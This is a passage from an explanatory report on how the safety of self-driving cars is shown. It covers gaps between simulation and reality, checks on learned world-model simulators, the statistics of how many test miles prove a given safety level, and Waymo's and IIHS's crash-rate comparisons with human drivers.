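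In that one unsafe run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Two other runs of the same case were safe. Because track results generally varied widely, a single track run is a poor standard for judging a simulator. In one case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings to find out what went wrong in the six unsafe runs. In four, the planning software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian dummy and going ahead of it. In another, the software wrongly predicted that the dummy would walk around the car. In the sixth, the only run with a collision, the perception software lost track of the dummy for at least a second and the car crept forward into it.

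Some of the mismatch came from the experiment itself. For example, the platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so somebody started it by hand when a timer ran out. To correct for such differences, the team measured the dummy's movements in four of the track runs and used them to re-simulate each run five times. Even then, the simulated and real cars were 5 to 11 units apart at the worst moment, on a measure that combines metres of distance and seconds of delay. Repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by only 1 to 4 units. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

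With a small enough worst-case difference, a guarantee established in simulation would also hold on the road. If the real car never strayed more than 1 metre from its simulated path, and the pedestrian behaved identically, a simulated gap of 4 metres would ensure a real gap of at least 3. With differences of 5 metres or more, almost no simulated gap at a city junction is large enough to ensure a real one, and Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator could not support such guarantees.

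### Errors in both directions from one simulator

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested two driving systems on a small model car and in a simulated copy of its surroundings. One was an end-to-end network that steered by camera and had learned from real images of the first test room. The other was a modular system that detected obstacles by lidar. The researchers also tried two hybrids of simulation and real driving. In one, the real car drove around the room but its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they added virtual objects to the real sensor data.

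The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. On an easier course in the first room, neither system failed in any setting.

| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard course in first room | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course in first room | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
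| End-to-end, second room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the same simulator produced only false alarms for the end-to-end system and gave false confidence in the modular one. In the second room it gave false confidence in the end-to-end system, probably because it did not reproduce the unfamiliar background that caused the network's errors in reality. No single correction, such as treating every simulated result as too optimistic, would have fixed all three mismatches.

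The researchers traced the modular system's failures by giving its planner the true positions of the obstacles instead of the lidar's estimates. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, so perception had caused the failures. The simulator also had a large actuation error. In left turns, its car followed a circle with a radius 45 percent too small. This error did not change any result once the planner had the correct positions, so the size of a mismatch is a poor guide to whether it affects the results.

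The runs were few and used a toy-sized car indoors, and full-size cars may behave differently. The mixed-reality results are still encouraging because they matched the real number of failures in every row without requiring a real obstacle in the car's path.

### What 235 studies leave unmeasured

The 2026 mapping study shows that researchers seldom check whether a mismatch between simulation and reality changes a test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 relevant studies. Of these, 76 percent try to reduce the reality gap, and 94 percent report some kind of validation or measurement.

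But the measurements are usually narrow. The mapping study sorts most of them into four families: how well simulated sensor data match real data, how the ADS behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use measurements from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Safety outcomes are measured least often, in 34 studies, and only eight of those report pass-fail results or how often a human had to take over.

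A typical paper might show that a new lidar model produces more realistic points in rain, but this would not show that the car brakes at a different moment or that a failed test becomes a pass. Using several kinds of measurement does not prove such a link either, and the mapping study could not determine how many papers establish one. Nobody can therefore work out from this literature how often a simulated pass is wrong. The figures also cover only peer-reviewed work, so they may miss good evidence that companies do not publish.

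The mapping study calls for shared collections of paired simulated and real runs that include complete pass-fail tables, like the one from GoMentum, and separate routine cases from those close to the pass mark. Researchers would also have to publish more of their material, since 80 percent of the 235 studies released no code, data or other test material.

### Simulators that generate their own scenes

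A conventional simulator computes each scene from three-dimensional models and equations that engineers have written. A world model is a neural network trained mostly on video to predict what follows a given scene and action. To test a car with a world model, engineers feed the predicted images to the car's driving software and feed the software's actions back into the model, which then predicts the next images.

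Waymo announced such a simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. The company started with Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can type a description to change the weather or add an animal. They can also rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or change what the car does. For example, they can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and see what might have happened if it had gone first.

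Many existing simulators rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions, and their images degrade when the simulated car goes far from the recorded route. A world model can generate the missing view. Waymo also argues that Genie 3's training on a huge range of videos lets it depict things its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant. This partly answers the objection that a search can vary only what testers thought to model. However, Waymo's announcement gives no measurement of how closely generated drives match real ones, and some of these rare scenes may have no real drive to compare against.

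Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that results from world models should not count as evidence until someone has checked the models. An engineer can test a conventional simulator's tyre equations against a real tyre, but a world model has no separate tyre equations to test. It has also learned mainly from recordings of ordinary driving, whereas a safety test often involves an unusual event, such as a hard swerve towards the kerb. The model will still produce a convincing video of the swerve, but little in its training data supports that prediction.

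### A ladder for learned simulators

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires all the levels below it.

| Level | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks realistic and stays stable |
| L1 | Different driving actions lead to correspondingly different videos |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses tests outside them |
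| L3 | Engineers can detect failures outside those conditions and tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused them |
| L4 | Within those conditions, good results in simulation predict good results in reality |

A result counts as safety evidence only at L4, which requires a paired comparison like the one Fremont and colleagues made. A result at L0 supports no conclusion about the car.

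The researchers tested two openly available world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), to see whether realistic video goes along with accurate reactions. They gave each model 400 driving clips with a command such as "curve left", and used another neural network to identify the manoeuvre in the generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
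| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 52 | 86 |
| Commands followed (chance would give 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time for which the average error stays within half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the more realistic video but followed commands less well, so a developer who chose by appearance would have picked the worse simulator. The last row implies that Vista would have drifted too far even in a test as simple as an emergency stop from 30 mph, which takes about 2.4 seconds with the delay and brakes assumed in the earlier pedestrian example. Both models also simulated starting and stopping poorly.

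One pair of models is enough to show that appearance doesn't always match accuracy, but not how often the two differ. The network that judged the videos had an average error of 0.77 metres on real clips. Oefinger and colleagues used ready-made videos for Vista but generated Epona's themselves. The test compared the videos with the commands, not with real cars, so it covered only part of L2. It provides no direct evidence about Waymo's much newer model.

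The ladder is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that its levels are in the right order or that together they are sufficient. The upper levels are also hard to reach at present, because L2 requires a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar conditions and L3 requires records of real failures, which are scarce. Even so, buyers and regulators can use the ladder to ask any company with an impressive video which levels it has evidence for.

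### Whether each new version needs a new check

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy, the part of the software that chooses what the car does. This objection also applies to conventional simulators.

Suppose extensive real driving has shown that a simulator gives the accident probability of one driving policy to within one in a billion. The developer then updates the software, and the new policy has a one in 100 million chance of making an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. Simulated drivers cope with this manoeuvre better than real ones do, but nobody discovered this because the old policy never made it. The simulator can therefore miss an accident risk ten times larger than its supposed margin of error. To rule this out, the developer would have to validate the simulator again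 for the new policy, which takes as much real driving as testing the car without a simulator.

The small-car experiment contains an example of this on a much less demanding scale. In the second room, the modular system had no failures in simulation or reality, so a tester who used it to check the simulator would have found perfect agreement. That tester would then have trusted the simulator when the end-to-end system also passed in simulation, although that system failed every real run.

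The argument proves that a simulator's agreement with real driving for one policy does not guarantee agreement for another, but engineers can still reuse some of their testing after an update. A car's brakes work the same way whichever version of the software applies them, so a well-tested brake model can serve many versions. It is less certain that the simulator will still reproduce how other people react or, if the software uses a neural network, how the network responds to artificial images. The objection matters most for very rare accidents. Developers need far fewer drives to check whether the simulator can tell which of two versions brakes more smoothly.

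One possible approach is to set an upper bound on the simulator's error for every situation and action, so that the bound holds whatever policy chooses the actions. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this for the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. They try each permitted command from many starting positions, run the simulator repeatedly because its results vary, and compare the average next position with the model's prediction. They fit a function that lies above all the differences, with extra margins for the positions between samples and for the limited number of runs. With a stated probability, the average difference never exceeds this function.

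So far, Sangeerth and colleagues have applied the method only to a small wheeled robot and a pendulum. They also assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, which is the point in dispute. The method would be difficult to scale up to traffic. Three numbers describe the robot's position and heading, and ten values of each give 1,000 starting points. For a traffic scene with six vehicles and four numbers for each, the same grid has 10²⁴ points. The extra margins are also valid only if small changes in position have limited effects, which may not be true when a human driver suddenly decides to give way.

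*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, takes a more practical approach by using real drives to correct simulated results. It pairs recorded real drives with simulations of the same scenes. For example, the closest distance to another vehicle might average 10 metres in 100 real drives, 12 metres in their simulated versions and 11 metres in 1,000 further simulations. The 100 drives then appear to have had about a metre more clearance than usual, so if real and simulated distances rise and fall together, the best estimate for real driving is about 9 metres. The simulator's constant error of 2 metres cancels out. The gain in precision is proportional to the square of the correlation between real and simulated results, so a simulator whose results correlate weakly with real ones merely adds little.

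The team tested this with 138 pairs of real and simulated drives at intersections and 75 on curvy roads, plus 1,204 extra simulations. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle and how far the car strayed from the lane centre. The correlations between real and simulated results were above 0.9, and the method cut the variance of the estimates by 70 to 83 percent. For the closest distance at intersections, 138 real drives combined with simulation gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have given alone. In a separate test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the direct method gave almost no improvement.

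These results are some of the best published evidence that a simulator can agree with real driving, but they do not refute Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Every real and simulated scene used the same driving policy. Because the simulator rebuilt each scene from its recording, the car probably stayed close to the recorded path, where agreement is easiest. Luo and colleagues leave changing policies to future work, so for now a developer would need new pairs of real and simulated scenes after each major update. A few hundred pairs may be enough to estimate an average distance. To check a crash rate, the developer would need real crashes to pair with simulated ones, and a car with as many police-reported crashes per mile as human drivers would have to drive about 5 million miles to have ten.

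## What a given number of test miles can prove

Road testing avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but serious crashes are so rare that even a long record without one may be weak evidence of safety. Probability theory can quantify that evidence, provided the car and the roads stay the same.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal event in every mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. The probability of driving n miles without such an event is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF). To rule out a rate with 95 percent confidence, the car must drive so far that a car with that rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, nF has to reach about 3. This gives the rule of three:

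upper limit on the rate = 3 / miles driven without an event

US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its own rate is no higher, a self-driving car must drive about 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. NHTSA's estimate for 2025 is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives almost the same distances.

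The required distance also depends on the chosen confidence level. It is 422 million miles at 99 percent and 64 million at 50 percent, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components. These confidence levels are not the probability that the car is safe, because the calculation ignores everything known about the car before the test.

### Three questions from RAND

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of calculation to deaths, injuries and crashes. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to do three things:

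| Aim, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no events at all, that the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
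| Show that a rate 20 percent below the human one really is lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The times are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. No known fleet was that large in 2016. Commercial fleets have since grown larger than that, so they can cover the same required distance in less time. With 2,000 cars, the times for deaths would fall to 7.5 months in the top row and about 26 years in the bottom row.

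The test in the top row requires a perfect record, though its mileage looks achievable for injuries and crashes. A car as safe as the average human driver has a 5 percent chance of passing it. A car twice as safe has a 22 percent chance, and one ten times as safe still fails about a quarter of the time.

The bottom row allows for some deaths, which makes it hard to tell a real improvement from luck. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a car that is 20 percent safer about 99. Counts of that size typically vary by about 10 either way, so a difference of 25 is usually large enough to detect. If the car were only 5 percent safer, the difference would be 6 deaths, which could easily be chance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that detecting a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for their fleet.

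Detecting a large improvement takes far less driving. A car that halves the death rate would need about 1.8 billion miles, and one that cuts it by 80 percent would need about 580 million. These figures come from an exact calculation to the same standard (an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement), because the RAND formula becomes inaccurate when it predicts only a few deaths.

All of these figures are based on a fixed, exactly known human rate, but that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock point out that allowing for this uncertainty would require still more miles. They conclude that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before releasing a car, and recommend pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

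### Mobileye's 30 billion miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a much stricter target of one death per billion hours of driving. They put the human rate at one death per million hours and assume that society will accept machine drivers only if they are a thousand times safer. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, which they give as the distance needed for enough statistical evidence.

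Thirty billion miles is only the inverse of the target rate. A car that just met the target would have a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of driving that far without a death, and a car very slightly worse would have almost the same chance. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a car meets the target takes about 90 billion miles without a death.

The paper's mathematical result is sound but more modest. If an accident has probability p per trial, the chance of having no accident in 1/p trials is at least e⁻², or about 14 percent. A test of that length therefore cannot reliably distinguish the car from one that never has accidents.

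The Mobileye paper's death rate for human drivers also seems too high. One death per million hours at 30 mph is 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, three times the official figure. This and the missing factor of three explain why the paper gives 30 million miles as the testing needed to show that a car matches human drivers, while Kalra and Paddock give 275 million.

The thousandfold improvement is a judgement about what the public will tolerate, modelled on airbags and aircraft. If regulators required only a tenfold improvement, the test distance would be a hundred times shorter.

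### The same problem in aviation software

Civil aviation has long aimed for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend a target this strict in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

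Testing cannot show that software meets a very low failure-rate target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would fail once every 10 billion hours on average, so testers running one copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

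Some engineers hoped to shorten testing with reliability growth models, which use the falling failure rate during debugging to predict the rate after further repairs. Butler and Finelli of NASA fitted such a model to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six stages of debugging. According to the model, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs were fixed, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

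Littlewood and Strigini explain that fixing bugs found in testing improves reliability more slowly over time. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early and engineers remove them, so the remaining bugs cause failures less often, and fixing each one helps less. In one command and control system, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

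Self-driving cars face a less extreme version of this problem. Human driving at 30 mph causes about 330 deaths per billion hours, so matching human drivers is a much easier target than aviation's, and a large fleet collects hours quickly. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western aviation regulators require software developers to follow approved practices instead of providing statistical proof. That works less well for self-driving cars, because the established ways of checking conventional software do not carry over to machine learning.

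### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The rule of three does not account for evidence from simulation or proofs. Bayesian inference can, because it starts from a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before the test. The test results then update these probabilities. But the assessor must assign a probability to every possible rate, and when a test produces few events or none, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

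In conservative Bayesian inference, as used in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states only how confident they are before the test that the car has met a safety goal. The method then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with this statement would give after the test.

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the worst case, the other 10 percent is the chance that the car is just worse than a human driver, since a much worse car would soon cause a death. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 2.1. The safe car will almost certainly cause no deaths in the test. The test must therefore be long enough that the worse car would have only about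 a 47 percent chance (1/2.1) of causing none, which takes 69 million miles.

If the assessor starts only 10 percent sure, the odds must rise 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. That is more than the 275 million from the rule of three, although the two kinds of confidence do not mean quite the same thing.

Most of the saving comes from the 90 percent, so the assessor has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest doing this with simulation results and conventional verification of a simple safety monitor that can stop the car. A monitor that relies on the same faulty list of road users as the planner would provide less support. A small doubt can also account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an engineer who is 90 percent sure that the probability of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission, but thinks it would otherwise be one in 100. The average risk is then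 about one in 1,000.

The method also requires many more miles once people have died. In one example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim for which the other methods require 5 to 6.4 billion. An assessor who has stated confidence only in a particular goal also can't use this method to claim a rate better than that goal, no matter how many miles the car drives.

### Building confidence in stages

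A developer planning a pilot service needs to know whether the next few months will be safe, which is easier to show than a lifetime accident rate. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much future driving a record of past driving supports, and call this amount the confidence horizon.

If a developer is 92 percent sure that a vehicle has no design fault that could cause a mishap, and the vehicle then drives a million miles without a mishap, the worst-case calculation gives 95 percent confidence that the next 5 million miles will also be free of mishaps. A fault that causes frequent mishaps would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes them very rarely will probably not cause one soon, so the worst case is a fault with a mishap rate between the two.

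With a fleet of constant size, two safe months support another ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet covers future miles faster, and a safe year supports only about another year and a half. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, a 2014 paper on aircraft software, describes a similar approach, in which flight tests need only support a small fleet's first six months, and the record from those months then supports the next six.

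Past driving can justify only a limited amount of further driving. To be 95 percent confident in safety over 100 times the distance already driven, the developer would have to be about 95 percent sure at the start, so the driving would have added almost nothing. Under this method, a single mishap removes all confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider it suitable for the whole life of a vehicle with a simple task, such as a truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for early operation, because such complex cars probably have faults and will eventually have mishaps.

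### Representative roads and independent miles

All these calculations assume that test miles resemble the miles the car will drive in service. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a developer could collect "low value" miles on empty roads. If a car were to operate only in cities, and only a tenth of its 275 million test miles were driven there, only 27.5 million miles would be relevant. The upper limit on its death rate would then be about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human average. A developer can partly correct for this by analysing each type of road separately, but each type then needs enough miles of its own.

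The calculations also assume that crashes are independent, meaning that a crash in one mile does not make a crash in another more likely. Deaths are not strictly independent, because one crash can kill several people, so it is better to count fatal crashes. A more serious problem is that all the cars in a fleet run the same software. If it mishandles flooded roads, a single storm could cause several crashes in one evening, after years with almost none. Zhao and colleagues and Bishop and colleagues accept independence as an approximation when mishaps are rare. The approximation is least convincing for faults like this one, because a million miles in dry weather give almost no information about how the cars will handle flooded roads.

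### What a software update does to old miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that testing must start again if even a single line of code changes, because the change might have introduced a new failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires that the miles behind a reliability claim come from the same version of the software. A developer would probably redesign the car after a fatal crash, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that this could make the earlier data on deaths obsolete.

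If test miles count only for the software version that drove them, a developer can say very little about deaths. A fleet that covers 5 million miles a month and receives new software every six weeks drives 7.5 million miles on each version. If nobody dies over that distance, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that the version's death rate is below 40 per 100 million miles. The same distance is almost twice what a clean record on injuries would require, so the developer could still learn something useful about less severe harm.

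One reply is that most updates are small and leave the safety monitor unchanged, so the car's overall accident rate may hardly change. This is reasonable for a corrected street name but not for a retrained neural network, because new driving software can get the car into situations that the unchanged monitor handles badly. Littlewood and Strigini caution that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate.

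A better reply is to give the old miles partial credit, depending on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues continue their example of a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | About 19 million |
| 80 percent | About 170 million |

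The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed, because the assessor had strong prior confidence in the old version but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. The method allows for the possibility that the old version was excellent and the update made it less safe, which miles driven in the old version cannot rule out. Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles in the old version even increase the distance that the new one needs.

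The same approach works when the conditions change but the car stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of either counting all the old evidence or discarding it. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14 percent to 9 percent, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones.

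These results make evidence for "no worse" very valuable. A developer can collect it by running both versions through the same simulations, but this can miss a new fault that the simulator does not reproduce. Raising confidence in "no worse" from 80 to 99 percent saves about 150 million miles in the example, but it is hard to see how anyone could reliably tell those two levels apart.

### Disengagements and near misses

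Disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over or the ADS hands back control, are more frequent than crashes and so provide more data over the same number of miles. California has published companies' reports of disengagements during road tests, which made them the most widely available statistic on self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues found that reliability growth models could predict future disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's reports, and recommended using such forecasts to plan tests but not to judge safety.

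Test drivers may intervene less often because the software has improved, but also because the company has moved its tests to quieter roads or told drivers to intervene later. A count of interventions includes some that are unnecessary, such as when a driver is merely uncomfortable, and leaves out dangerous moments that nobody notices. As the software gets better, drivers may trust it more and watch less closely, so they miss more of the remaining dangers. A regulator that rewarded low counts would give companies a reason to discourage interventions that keep people safe.

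The bigger problem is that the share of disengagements that would have ended in a crash can change between versions. Suppose one version has 100 disengagements per 100,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of them would have ended in a crash if the driver had not taken over. The next version has only 10 over the same distance, but one in 20 would have ended in a crash. Disengagements have fallen by 90 percent, but the car on its own would crash five times as often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that "almost an accident" predicts accidents in the rare, difficult cases that matter most.

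Developers can improve the count by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. This removes many harmless events, but differences between the simulation and reality then affect the result.

Developers can also record near misses, such as hard braking or passing very close to a pedestrian, in cars without a test driver. These events help them find faults before anyone is hurt. To convert near misses into a crash rate, however, a developer must know how many occur per crash, and that ratio may differ between human drivers and an ADS, or between two versions of the software. Measuring the ratio requires crash data, which near misses were meant to replace.

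The records also need enough detail to distinguish kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a monitor that decides whether to let the car's plan go ahead. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two dangers. A log that gives only the total of four failures does not show how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even attempts to use such records cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

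## Crash records of driverless fleets in service

Passenger fleets without test drivers have no disengagements to count, so researchers study their crashes instead. Waymo's cars have driven enough rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) for researchers to compare their rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers, but not yet their rate of fatal crashes. The comparison requires a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, and much of the disagreement about Waymo's record is about how to calculate it.

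### Counting the same crashes for cars and people

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while an ADS or a Level 2 system is switched on, or within 30 seconds after it is switched off. In a 2026 comment to NHTSA, IIHS called it the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. NHTSA uses it mainly to find defects. The order does not require companies to report their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

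The reports include many events that a human driver would not report to the police. In one, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that, excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting, bringing it closer to the one for police reports, but human drivers still leave many crashes unreported.

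Waymo's researchers concentrate on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers divide the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. They do not adjust the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are if some of those crashes also go unreported.

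The researchers leave out freeways. Within each city, they give the most weight to human crash rates in the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, and Waymo's data page explains why with a two-car example. Two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, although each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car then drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet. It has also crashed once in 100 miles, but it looks twice as bad as the human drivers if their rate is given as 0.5. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The national figure of one reported crash every 530,000 miles is therefore the wrong benchmark for a fleet.

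### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's latest figures, announced in September 2026, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They include every qualifying crash, whoever caused it. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences on Waymo's page.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
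|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

The correction for unreported crashes increases the estimated reduction in injury crashes, but the reduction would still be about 74 percent without it. The reduction is largest where vehicles cross paths at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

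With only three serious crashes, the estimated crash rate is uncertain. If such crashes are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance, or about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. This is well below the benchmark of 0.21 and, if that benchmark is treated as exact, represents a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. Evidence from single cities can be much weaker. Atlanta had no serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 15 percent chance of having none.

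The count may also be slightly too low. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and lists the outcome as unknown if it cannot obtain the report before publication. Its percentages imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area. Yet a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo in Tempe, a Phoenix suburb, in September 2025. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report of another crash, in nearby Scottsdale in June 2026. A fast-moving SUV hit a stopped Waymo, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. At least one of these crashes seems to be missing from the count, perhaps because Waymo had no police report or because the police classed the injuries as less severe. Even six serious crashes would be about 90 percent fewer than 58.

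The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied Waymo's method to 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. It found statistically significant reductions in all three outcomes. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less common than among human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. In June 2026 Waymo reported similar results over 220 million miles, with reductions of 94, 82 and 82 percent.

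### The IIHS study and the San Francisco puzzle

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers without estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They read company reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors and assumed that someone who complained of pain but left the scene would probably not have made a report. They accepted a judgment if at least two of the three researchers agreed, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

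The study began with 1,692 records. Removing duplicates, crashes on private property, incidents that were not crashes and similar cases left 736 crashes, of which 159 were, or may have been, serious enough for a police report. Driverless Waymos were in 64 of these 159. Over about 50 million miles, their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent).

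| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, which are consistent with any rate from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. It therefore gives almost no information about whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers there.

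The IIHS figure of 35 percent for San Francisco differs from the 90 percent reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports there, partly because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged vehicles. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of about 75 percent, although Waymo had only five such crashes. Police there may also record fewer minor crashes by human drivers. About 53 percent of the human crashes in the San Francisco data involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. Part of that gap reflects Arizona's lower reporting threshold, which was $300 of damage compared with $1,000 in California.

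The other main reason is that the IIHS benchmark covers San Francisco's whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's driverless cars mostly stayed within the city in those years. Applying Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to the IIHS rates shows how much this difference in area matters.

| Area | IIHS human injury rate, per million miles | The same, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
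|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
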